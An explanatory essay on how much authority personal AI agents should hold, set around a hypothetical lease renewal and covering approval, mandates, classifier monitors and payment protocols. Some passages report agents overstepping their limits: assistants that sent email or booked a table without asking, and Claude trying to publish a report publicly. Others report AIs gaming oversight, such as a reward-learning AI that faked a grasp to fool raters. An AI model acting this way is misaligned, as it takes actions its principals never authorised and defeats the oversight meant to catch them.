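# Human in, on, or out of the loop: how much authority AI agents acting for individuals should hold

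## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as browsing websites, sending messages, filling in forms and moving money. The person an agent acts for is its principal. An agent that acts for one person, using that person's accounts, money or voice, is a delegate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a series of decisions about who does which task, along with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, and a clear statement of roles and boundaries. For an individual, the boundaries cause most of the difficulty.

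A principal gives a delegate a mandate by setting limits in advance on what it may do without asking. Mandates vary in how much authority they give. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, where the agent speaks for the person without constraint, from scoped delegation, which covers only some of the person's powers, and conditional delegation, which holds only when stated conditions are met. A delegate can choose badly among the acts its mandate allows, or it can step outside them, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) scores these as separate failures. Acting outside the mandate is overreach even if the act turns out well.

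A hypothetical tenant pays $1,500 a month on a lease that ends in sixty days, and she would like to stay. Her delegate can read and send her email, see her bank balance and sign documents in her name. Her landlord is a company with several thousand flats. Its AI staff all work under one set of pricing rules, answer any message within seconds, and are renewing hundreds of other leases the same afternoon. The landlord is a central organisation, meaning a company or state body whose AI systems work under one direction. The tenant's mandate tells her delegate to renew for twelve months at up to $1,600 a month and not to agree to a larger deposit. She forgot to say whether the delegate may tell the landlord what she earns.

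### What happens if the person does nothing

The phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are familiar from the debate on autonomous weapons, but people use them loosely. Most cases can be sorted by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

- **In the loop:** nothing happens. The delegate has drafted an acceptance at $1,590, and the draft sits there until the tenant approves it.
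- **On the loop:** the act goes ahead unless she stops it. The delegate tells her it will accept at six o'clock, and until six she can cancel.
- **Out of the loop:** the act goes ahead regardless. The delegate accepts, and she reads about it afterwards.

This matches the usage that defence analyst Paul Scharre set out in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, published by War on the Rocks. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) applies the same three terms to AI agents but defines "out of the loop" more loosely, to include an agent that acts alone "with occasional guidance". The stricter definition is more useful here because guidance about the next negotiation cannot change a lease that the delegate has already signed.

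"On the loop" is the hardest category to apply, because it requires the person to have both a way to stop the act and enough time to use it. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* describes how Scharre and his co-author Michael Horowitz put certain weapons on the loop even though they have to fire faster than a human can react, because the human can stop later shots. By the do-nothing test, the first shot is out of the loop. So is a lease acceptance at three in the morning with a ten-second veto window, even if the settings page labels it "on the loop".

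Some agents also lack a documented way for a person to stop them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four others ran autonomously with no documented stop. Five offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions live, which was about as close as consumer products then came to the textbook version of on the loop.

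### The ten-step scale of 1978

Engineers had a finer scale long before AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were working on the remote control of undersea vehicles, where full automation was out of reach and full manual control was tedious and error-prone. They described ten levels in between and at the ends. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint the condensed version that most people cite:

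- At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers all the options, then a few, then one.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
- At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto.
- At level 7 it acts and then always informs the human. At level 8 it informs only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

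By the do-nothing test, the person is in the loop up to level 5, where nothing happens unless they act, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop from level 7 upward. The top four levels differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. This difference matters because a tenant who hears about a bad clause the same evening can at least complain while the landlord still remembers the conversation.

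Johnson and colleagues make several criticisms of the scale, two of which matter for delegates. First, the numbers suggest that the machine's power rises with each level, which needn't be true. A computer whose job is only to collect the options still makes much of the decision if it filters them and the person has no other way of knowing what they were. A delegate is in this position when it shows the tenant three of the landlord's five offers and leaves the choice to her. Second, Sheridan and Verplank's original title restricted the table to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole activities. Sheridan himself later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels.

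### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out a scale for present-day agents based on the role left to the user. The last column of the table below, which is not from the paper, applies the do-nothing test to each role.

| Level and role | What the agent does | What the user can do | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps when called on; may suggest, but does not act on its suggestions | Plans and directs the work | In the loop |
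| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and works on its own tasks in parallel | Edits the plan; takes over any task at any time | In the loop for the plan, on the loop for the agent's share of the work |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the planning and the work; asks for preferences and feedback | Comments, pauses, requests changes; may have no way to take over | Mostly on the loop; in the loop wherever the agent waits for an answer |
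| 4. Approver | Does everything except pass blockers and consequential acts that need sign-off | Approves, refuses, supplies passwords | In the loop for those acts; on or out of the loop for the rest |
| 5. Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs; can shut the agent off | Out of the loop for each act; the off-switch halts only what comes next |

The two orderings don't match. The approver is at level 4, one step below full autonomy, but is still in the loop for the most important acts. If the tenant's delegate handles everything except the signature, it is a level 4 agent, but the tenant is as much in the loop for the signature as an operator would be. Two people can therefore both truthfully say they "keep a human in the loop" when one reads every email and the other only sees a single button at the end.

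Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make separately from how capable the agent is. In their example, an agent with the same model, tools and computer handles the same request at different levels of autonomy. The user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 2, when the agent runs into a paywalled article, it lets the user decide whether to get access. At level 4, it asks for passwords at login screens and otherwise skips what it can't open. At level 5, it produces the whole report alone.

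They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which grows with the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs unattended all day but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps checking back has high agency and low autonomy. A principal can therefore limit the two separately. The tenant can limit her delegate's autonomy by requiring approval before it signs anything, or limit its agency by taking away its ability to sign.

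Others tie autonomy more closely to capability. In the 2023 levels of Morris and colleagues, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises them, autonomy rises as capability advances. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written at ExxonMobil, takes a middle position that seems about right. Capability limits the most autonomy an agent can have, and within that limit an organisation decides how much to permit based on potential impact, reversibility and who will answer for the result. The paper compares agents to employees, who often need approval for things they are able to do. It also objects, fairly, that Feng and colleagues offer no procedure for choosing a level.

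Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy by running an agent on test tasks with no help, then adding user involvement round by round until it passes a set score. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. But a weaker model needs more help and so gets a lower level, which means the measure doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability. It is still true that whoever configures a delegate can give it less freedom than it could handle, or more, and that narrower claim is enough here.

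The person who uses an agent is often not the one who configures it. Staufer and colleagues found that two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave the user no way to be involved once a task was running. The configured level can also understate an agent's real autonomy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that this happens when a person's approvals are a formality.

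### The act, the plan and the mandate

A delegate usually has several levels. Staufer and colleagues rate ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's web-using assistant, at levels 2 to 4 because it does much of its work alone but needs the user's approval for steps such as checkout. HubSpot's business agents are at levels 1 to 3 while a customer sets them up and at level 5 once an automatic trigger runs them. Of the agent loops examined in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, 36% included human approval, concentrated where actions were destructive, financial, external or in live systems. Very small changes can move an act from one arrangement to another. For example, *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) contrasts an agent that writes an email reply and saves it as a draft with one that sends the same reply.

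*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust per task, per tool and per policy. For the tenant, one plausible setting would leave her out of the loop when the delegate asks what terms are on offer, on the loop for counter-offers under $1,600, and in the loop for the signature. She should probably also be in the loop before the delegate tells the landlord her income, because she can't take that information back, even if sharing it does no immediate harm.

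People also change the setting themselves as they use an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users of the company's coding agent had shifted from approving each step towards automatic approval, while interrupting more often when something looked wrong. These users moved from in the loop to on the loop.

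Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which loop is meant. Providence's *how much human oversight of autonomous weapons is necessary* (2024) discusses the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that calculates its own course to the target. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to launch, but no human is in it if it covers only the choice of course. The same problem arises with AI agents acting for individuals, where the loop can be drawn around a single act, a plan or a mandate.

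The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a specification for purchases by AI agents, already makes this distinction through two of its three primary types of signed credential. A Cart Mandate records the user's approval of the exact items in a specific cart. An Intent Mandate records the conditions under which the agent may buy something later, when the user is absent. The user is then in the loop for the limits but out of the loop for the purchase. After the user signs and leaves the session, the agent assembles a purchase, finds a mandate whose limits fit it, and pays.

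Approving a plan falls in between. The tenant might approve a plan for the agent to open at $1,500, concede in steps of $25 and settle by Friday, but not review individual concessions before the agent makes them.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the image of a loop is no longer useful now that systems are so complex. The image can certainly be stretched to fit almost any system. Johnson and colleagues note that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Similarly, every system has a human in the loop if the loop is drawn widely enough to include whoever switched it on. But specifying what the loop covers easily fixes this problem. Adding "for the signature" to "the tenant is in the loop", for example, turns a vague statement into a claim that someone could check.

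### Decision tempo

Decision tempo is how quickly a party goes from new information to a completed act. When a delegate has to ask, the tempo depends mostly on the person. Suppose a negotiation takes *n* exchanges, the delegate spends time *a* on each, and a share *p* of them need approval from a person who takes time *h* to answer. The delegate's side of the negotiation then takes

*n* × (*a* + *p* × *h*).

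Suppose the lease renewal takes ten exchanges, the delegate spends five seconds on each, and the tenant, who has a job, takes three hours on average to answer her phone. If she approves every message, her side takes a little over thirty hours. If she approves only the last one, it takes about three hours. If she approves none, it takes fifty seconds. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A faster model that spent one second on each exchange would save only forty seconds of the thirty hours. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that requiring confirmation for every action can eliminate the value of delegating.

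At the landlord company, a manager spends a morning on the pricing rules, and the AI staff apply them to several thousand leases. The company's humans are therefore in the loop for the mandate and out of it for the individual acts. Each tenant spends a morning thinking about just one lease. The company can also learn across its negotiations. If a firmer negotiating position works on the first hundred tenants in the morning, the AI staff can use it with all the others that afternoon, including those who haven't yet read their first offer.

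Acting together might help the tenants, but it slows them down even more. *Overlaying Governance* describes group delegation, in which an agent's authority is valid only once a set number of principals have approved. If 300 of 500 tenants have to agree before a shared delegate can reject a rent increase, the delegate must wait for the 300th approval, while the company needs only its own.

The slower side loses only if being late has consequences, and an offer that stands for a week survives a three-hour pause. But the company chooses how long its offers stand. Suppose it offers $1,590 for the next ten minutes and $1,650 after that, and only the lower rent is within the tenant's mandate. A delegate with authority to sign takes the $1,590, while one that must ask first will probably miss it, and if the tenant stays anyway she pays $720 more over the year. However, the delegate that signs has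 only ten minutes to check what else the company put in the lease, and no one else reads it first.

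## The case for approving every consequential act

On the most cautious view, the tenant's delegate should let the ten-minute offer lapse if she doesn't answer in time. It may read, search, compare and draft freely, but it must not complete any consequential act until she approves it. Miriam Vogel, who runs the AI governance organisation EqualAI, comes close to this position in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (2026). She wants independent testers to confirm that assistants ask before acting, and argues that permission to read an inbox should not automatically become permission to send email from it.

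In August 2026, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton's AI assistant, Instinct, sent an email for her without checking first. Stanton called the email "innocuous", so someone who judges acts only by their results would find little to complain about. She still told the assistant that it had broken her trust, and she disconnected her email, according to a post of hers that the compliance firm Captain Compliance reproduced.

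### Wrongs that do no harm

*Beyond the Harm Principle* (Ripstein, 2006) argues that people can wrong each other without doing any damage. Suppose a stranger lets himself into your house while you are at work, naps in your bed, leaves everything as it was, and you never find out. You have lost nothing, but he has wronged you, because who uses your bed is for you to decide. Supporters of approval would say the same about Stanton's email, because the account and the name on it were hers, so the decision to send it was hers too.

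How far this argument reaches depends on why people have such authority. John Gardner's *Ripstein on Private Authority* quotes Ripstein's later work, which holds that what you say about your body and property "goes simply because of your say-so". Gardner agrees that an owner's foolish decisions can still bind other people, but he thinks results can justify giving people wide authority over what is theirs, because doing so leads to less waste and cruelty than the alternatives. If it stopped doing so, that would be a reason to change the system. Neither philosopher is writing about software, but their disagreement matters for it. If Ripstein is right, a delegate does not become more entitled to sign a lease by choosing leases better than the tenant does. On Gardner's account, very good delegates could in principle weaken her claim to decide, although he adds that acting freely is sometimes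 more important than acting wisely.

Either way, the argument shows that a delegate needs authority, but not that the person must grant it one act at a time. The tenant exercises her authority when she writes a mandate, and a delegate that renews at $1,590 is following her instructions.

The usual reply is that a mandate rarely specifies what to do in a particular case. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes instructions to agents as inevitably incomplete, so an AI agent has to interpret them. It can misinterpret them in ordinary ways. Vogel reports that another investor, Jason Yeh, asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table, and he ended up with a $200 cancellation fee. A request for approval would have shown him the misunderstanding while he could still correct it for free.

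### Acts that nobody can take back

A second argument, which doesn't depend on who has the right to decide, is that some acts can't be undone. If the delegate holds a message back, the tenant can still send it an hour later, but she can't unsend a message the delegate has already sent. When it is unclear whether she wants an act, asking her first keeps both choices open. Vogel argues similarly that a shop may refund a mistaken purchase, but nobody can take back an intimate disclosure.

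This argument covers fewer acts than the argument from authority. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios about when agents should ask, includes the instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." An agent could move a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The instruction is the same in both cases, but only permanent deletion seems worth asking the user about.

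The argument also weakens when waiting is itself irreversible. Once the ten-minute offer expires, the tenant can't recover it, just as she can't unsend an email. She then has to weigh losing the cheaper rent against committing herself for a year to a lease she hasn't read, and she can't undo either.

### Which acts count as consequential

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, uses four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Binding the person by contract belongs on the list too, and a single email may be enough to do it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that an agent can bind its principal without express authority if the principal's words or conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the agent had authority. *Authenticated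 Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) adds that the other side need not verify every claim of authority, though it is uncertain how courts will apply these doctrines to AI agents. If a tenant has let her agent answer the landlord for weeks, she might have trouble disowning a reply in which it wrote "agreed".

Acts that change the delegate's own permissions also need approval, because they can let it act without approval later. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents help scientists run large computations. The platform's "approve" setting lets an agent read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. The agent must ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory, because doing so could change its permission settings. It must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine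 commands.

Supporters would let an agent read, search and draft without approval because these acts mostly change nothing outside the person's own files, and she can ignore the results. Private data is harder to classify. Yan counts looking at it as consequential, while a looser version of the view would count only revealing it to someone else. The tenant has already given her delegate access to her bank balance, so under the looser version the delegate could check the balance without her approval but would need approval to tell the landlord what it is.

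People disagree about when an agent should ask permission. Three computer science students labelled the 156 scenarios in Pochampally's benchmark, and at least two of them chose the same response in 149. The majority would have let the agent act in 69 of these and made it ask permission in 71, but all three students agreed in only 79. The majority would also have let the agent go ahead in eight of the twelve scenarios where the act went beyond the user's request, such as moving a meeting when the user had only asked to hear about conflicts. Three students are a very small panel, but their answers are some evidence that people don't see every unrequested act as a wrong.

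### What people say they want

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each of nine areas of life, for a total of 2,601 ratings across 45 tasks. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. "The entire amount" made up 15.0% of answers and "none" made up 16.0%, with the rest in between.

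The answers varied a lot by area. People were most willing to hand over communication completely (25.3%) and least willing to involve AI in mental health and emotional support, where 31.8% answered "none". They were split on personal finance, which ranked third for "the entire amount", at 17.0%, and second for "none", at 18.7%.

These figures don't show how many people want to approve an AI's actions, since a person can want an AI to do all the work and still want to sign off on it. The written answers are more relevant. One participant wanted an AI to coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy", meaning that the AI does much of the work while the person keeps the consequential decisions. But only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final say,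 while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task or take an action itself. The question didn't mention approval, so 8.8% probably understates the demand for it. Even so, the answers only weakly support calling bounded autonomy a general preference.

The survey's questions were also hypothetical, and most respondents said they knew AI well. Respondents who trusted the AI more wanted more automation, by about half a point for each additional point of trust on a five-point scale. If trust causes this preference, people may want less say as agents improve.

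In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech each spent about 45 minutes using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students did five tasks with invented documents and a test email account. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several measures, including how well it had done, how much they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

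| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers had classed the submission check as the highest-stakes task, but the students felt little need for the agent to ask first. It only told them which file was the final version, and they could check that before using the file. The email, however, went to another person and couldn't be unsent. All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, and 18 wanted a preview.

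Most of them also thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret". The students regretted that the agent had acted beyond what they would have authorised, more than any mistake in its output. A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

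The task called for sending the email, so in one sense the agent had permission. One student acknowledged telling it to send the email but still wanted a person to review it first, in case something needed to be added or left out. For this student, asking for an email to be sent did not mean approving that particular email. This distinction is probably the best available answer to the gap in the argument from authority.

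However, the finding about regret rests mostly on the email task, which also had the lowest success score, so weaker output may explain some of the lost trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them to participants first. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of another person seeing the result.

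People in the survey were most keen to hand over communication, while students in the experiment were most anxious about doing so. This may be because three of the survey's five communication tasks were drafting messages, translating and summarising, none of which requires the AI to send anything.

Yan asked about approval more directly. Thirty-five people from outside the software industry each set a standing rule for an agent in each of four categories, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules: 31 for spending, 31 for sending or publishing, 29 for deleting and 23 for private data. Some may have picked "ask" because the categories were too broad for a simple "allow" or "never".

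### The tenant's renewal, one reply at a time

Under this view, the tenant's delegate reads her current lease, looks up rents for similar flats, and lists every offer the landlord has made. It writes a reply proposing $1,550 and explains its reasoning beside the draft. She changes a sentence and approves the reply. The delegate sends exactly that text, and handles the next reply the same way.

The benefit is clearest when her instructions don't cover a situation. She forgot to say whether the delegate could reveal her income. When the landlord's AI staff ask for it, the delegate drafts an answer that includes the figure, and she takes a few seconds to delete it before the answer is sent. A delegate that didn't need her approval might have sent the figure and shown the landlord how much rent she could afford.

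The price is the thirty hours or so that approving every message takes, and she will probably miss any offer that lasts ten minutes.

### Delay and inattentive approval

Delay is a serious objection, but supporters of approval have several ways to reduce the number of requests.

One way is to ask less often. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that carries out routine, reversible acts without asking, gives the user perhaps thirty seconds' notice to cancel medium-risk acts, and blocks irreversible or costly acts until the user approves them. Yan suggests learning narrower rules from repeated answers, so that someone who keeps approving messages to one recipient could choose to stop being asked about that recipient. Another way is to group requests. *PrefIx* (2026), which models how users like agents to behave, includes a preference for confirming related actions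 all at once. The tenant could approve three questions to the landlord together at lunchtime.

She could also approve a plan instead of its steps. If she approves the plan and then the signature separately, she answers two requests instead of ten, for a total of six hours at three hours each.

These replies give up part of the original position. A thirty-second chance to cancel puts the person on the loop only if she is looking at her phone. Approving a plan lets the delegate send messages she hasn't seen, which is close to what upset the students. Supporters can reduce this problem by keeping plans specific and requiring separate approval for signatures and private data, but a loose enough plan is just a mandate. They still have to accept losing the ten-minute offer, though they may argue that a person shouldn't sign a lease she has no time to read.

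The other objection is that people stop paying attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that users click "approve" reflexively when there are too many prompts, but that the agent can do irreversible damage when there are too few. Trials of human approval give the objection some support. Supporters answer that people can pay more attention to each request when there are fewer of them. The framework would use fixed rules to block dangerous acts and allow low-risk ones, so that the person reviews only the rest. Pochampally and colleagues recommend showing the actual email or file change, so that the person can judge what the agent is about to do. Supporters can also point to tests in which agents that asked first overreached less often.

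Inattention weakens the argument from irreversibility more than the argument from authority. If the tenant taps "approve" without reading, she still can't recall the message, and her approval hasn't protected her. She has still agreed to it, just as someone who signs a contract unread has still signed it. But most people who choose "ask" probably expect a much larger benefit than that.

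## The case for limits set in advance and supervision during the work

If people stop reading what they approve, the tenant could use that attention to set her delegate's limits before it starts. On this view, the delegate acts freely within those limits while someone or something checks its work as it goes. It can accept the ten-minute offer at $1,590 without waiting for her because she has already given it the authority.

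A demanding version of this view is called supervised delegation. Its supporters want something between a tool, which does only what its interface allows, and a fully autonomous system, which pursues its own goals for as long as it runs. A supervised delegate makes and carries out decisions without waiting for anyone, but it tries to do only what the person intends within the task she gave it, and it has no lasting goals beyond that task. It never does anything she has explicitly forbidden, even if it has reason to think it understands her interests better than she does.

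This last rule lets a delegate refuse what its principal asks, such as forging a payslip, but not do what she has forbidden, such as sending a particular message. Supporters accept that such a delegate will miss some chances to be useful. If the tenant's delegate notices that her phone contract has become expensive, it doesn't switch her to a cheaper one, because she asked it only about the lease. If she insists on a lease that looks like a bad deal, it doesn't obstruct her. Supporters prefer these losses to letting the delegate's authority grow each time an unrequested act turns out well.

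The delegate also has to read its instructions as a competent person would. For example, the instruction "Renew for up to $1,600" covers asking for a copy of the new lease, even though the tenant never mentioned one.

The people who use the delegate supervise it by continuously evaluating what it does. They report when it misunderstood them or acted without being asked, and its developers use the reports to train later versions. A user would mark down even a welcome act if it fell outside the task. This is fairly easy to judge, since she needs to know only what she asked for and doesn't have to predict how the act will turn out.

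But supporters don't expect human supervision to be enough. As AI systems become more capable, people find it harder to tell the systems' mistakes from their excellent decisions, as already happens with moves in chess. A system that learns from people's ratings can also learn to fool the raters. In one experiment, a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, and the AI learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only looked like a grasp.

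So AI has to help supervise AI. One method trains a model to imitate human ratings, so that it can score far more behaviour than people could. Another, called debate, has two AIs argue for opposite conclusions while a person judges. These methods still need people. In experiments with the first method, when people stopped supplying new ratings, the supervised AIs eventually found bad behaviour that the model scored highly.

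### The delegation envelope

A delegate can stay within its task only if it can tell where the task ends. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose specifying this boundary as a "delegation envelope", the set of acts that someone has authorised in advance. An act belongs to the envelope only if it meets four conditions. The table applies these conditions to the tenant.

| Condition | What it covers | The tenant's rule |
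|---|---|---|
| Semantic | What the request means | Renew this flat for twelve months at up to $1,600 a month, with no larger deposit |
| Evidentiary | Which information the delegate may rely on | The full text of the new lease and rents for similar flats from the past week, never the landlord's own summary |
| Procedural | How the delegate must work | Compare every clause with the old lease before signing; keep a copy of each message |
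| Institutional | What the delegate has authority to do | Negotiate and sign within these terms; never tell the landlord her income |

The delegate acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and outside it either passes the decision to someone with authority or does nothing. If the landlord offers $1,590 on otherwise unchanged terms, the delegate checks the lease and signs within the ten minutes. If the offer is $1,590 plus a compulsory $15 service charge, the delegate asks her, because she never said whether her ceiling includes charges. An eighteen-month lease is outside the envelope, and so is any answer to a question about her income. Writing out the rules under four headings might also have reminded her to decide how to handle questions about her income.

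A delegate can rarely be certain that an act meets all four conditions, so Armesto and Kolb add a version based on probability. The delegate may carry out an act *a* if

Pr(*a* meets all four conditions) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) is how grave the act is and the threshold α never falls as gravity rises. Suppose the tenant's threshold is 80% for a counter-offer and 99% for a signature. If the delegate is 95% confident that the new repairs clause means the same as the old one, it may make a counter-offer on that basis, but it must ask her before it signs.

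Checking acts one at a time isn't enough, because acts that are each allowed can be forbidden in combination. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an organisation that lets the same person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for one payment. Similarly, suppose the landlord asks the tenant's delegate whether $1,500 is less than a third of her monthly income, and the delegate answers yes. The landlord then asks about $1,600, and the delegate answers no. The delegate never states her income, but the two answers together place it between $4,500 and $4,800 a month. Her envelope therefore needs a rule that covers the whole conversation.

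Armesto and Kolb have not tested the proposed envelope in a working system. The probabilities are an obvious weak point, since an overconfident delegate will too often judge that it is inside the envelope. Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring how much an envelope changes when someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning, which would at least expose some bad boundaries.

### A second AI that checks each action

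Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a working design of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans.

Before Claude takes an action, such as running a command, the software applies any permission rules the user has written. It ignores rules broad enough to let Claude run arbitrary code, because they would bypass the next step, a check by an automated classifier. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and compares the action with what the user wanted. For some commands it receives extra facts, such as whether the destination of a code upload is public or private.

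If the action passes, Claude carries it out immediately. If the classifier blocks it, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier is supposed to always block a few actions, including sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

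Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. Nobody had told Claude to keep the report off public sites, but publishing it was plainly outside the task.

By the do-nothing test, the user is out of the loop for actions that pass the checker, because they usually take effect before anyone could react. The user is back in the loop when Claude asks a question or manual approval returns. If the tenant's delegate had a similar checker, it could block each reply that revealed her income. After the third block, she would probably get a question on her phone and learn that the landlord won't continue without the figure. That is useful to know, and a delegate that kept trying new wordings might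 not have told her.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Signing a lease is arguably the equivalent for a tenant, so even this design might leave that step to her.

### Paying while the buyer is away

Payment mandates apply the same idea to shopping. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 of its payments protocol, AP2, which added support for purchases made while the buyer is absent. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale, when a buyer who had to approve the purchase might well lose them.

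The new version has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for how it may pay. Each can be open, meaning that it contains limits, or closed, meaning that it covers one exact purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and its worked examples describe a purchase with the buyer absent:

1. While the buyer is still present, the agent drafts open mandates containing her limits, such as a budget and which cards it may use.
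2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model behind it, shows her the drafts. It confirms her identity, perhaps by fingerprint, and signs the mandates. They include the agent's own cryptographic key, which ties their use to that agent. The buyer then leaves.
3. The agent assembles a purchase, and the shop signs a record of exactly what is in it. The agent signs closed mandates that link this purchase to the buyer's limits.
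4. The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, checks the payment against her payment limits and issues a payment token. The shop checks the purchase against her limits on what to buy, and starts the payment.
5. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts. Together with the mandates, these can serve as evidence in a dispute.

If the shop or the credential provider can't tell whether the purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the purchase herself. Another rule covers a sequence of acts. The agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, which stops it from buying the tickets twice.

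The main difference from auto mode is that AP2 requires checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer for the same input. The drawback is that somebody has to define each type of limit in advance, with a format and a procedure for evaluating it. "At most $1,600" is easy to express this way, but "no worse than my current lease" is not. Auto mode's classifier can judge the vaguer limit, but will sometimes get it wrong.

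AP2 also relies on the other party to do some of the checking. This could hurt the tenant, because a landlord that saw her ceiling could use it to set next year's rent. The protocol reduces this risk by putting budgets in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. It also requires agents to disclose only the limits relevant to the purchase. But one company may play several of these roles, and a landlord that processed its own payments might see her ceiling.

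The protocol now belongs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for signing in without passwords. Nishant Kaushik, its chief technology officer, writes that existing payment systems are built on the assumption that a person is present at checkout, and offer little support for consent given in advance. The alliance is developing standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a companion system by Mastercard and Google for proving what a user authorised.

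*Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September 2026 that just 26 sites had adopted the Universal Commerce Protocol, the shopping standard that AP2 was designed to work with. EMVCo, the body behind the technical standards for chip cards, is also developing a way for shops and banks to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

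### Correcting a delegate afterwards

Some supervision can happen only after the agent has acted. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where AI agents discuss policy questions for absent users. An agent interviews its user and records her views in a memory file. On a schedule she sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges it knows enough to represent her. It writes an opinion in her name, ranks the proposed consensus statements, and may propose one itself. She can later edit or withdraw what it said, and the site then recalculates the result.

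Supervision after the fact ought to be easy on Habermolt. The user is out of the loop when her agent speaks, but an opinion on the site can still be revised, unlike a signed lease. The site also sends her a weekly email in which an AI judge picks out the recent action most likely to misrepresent her.

By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one.

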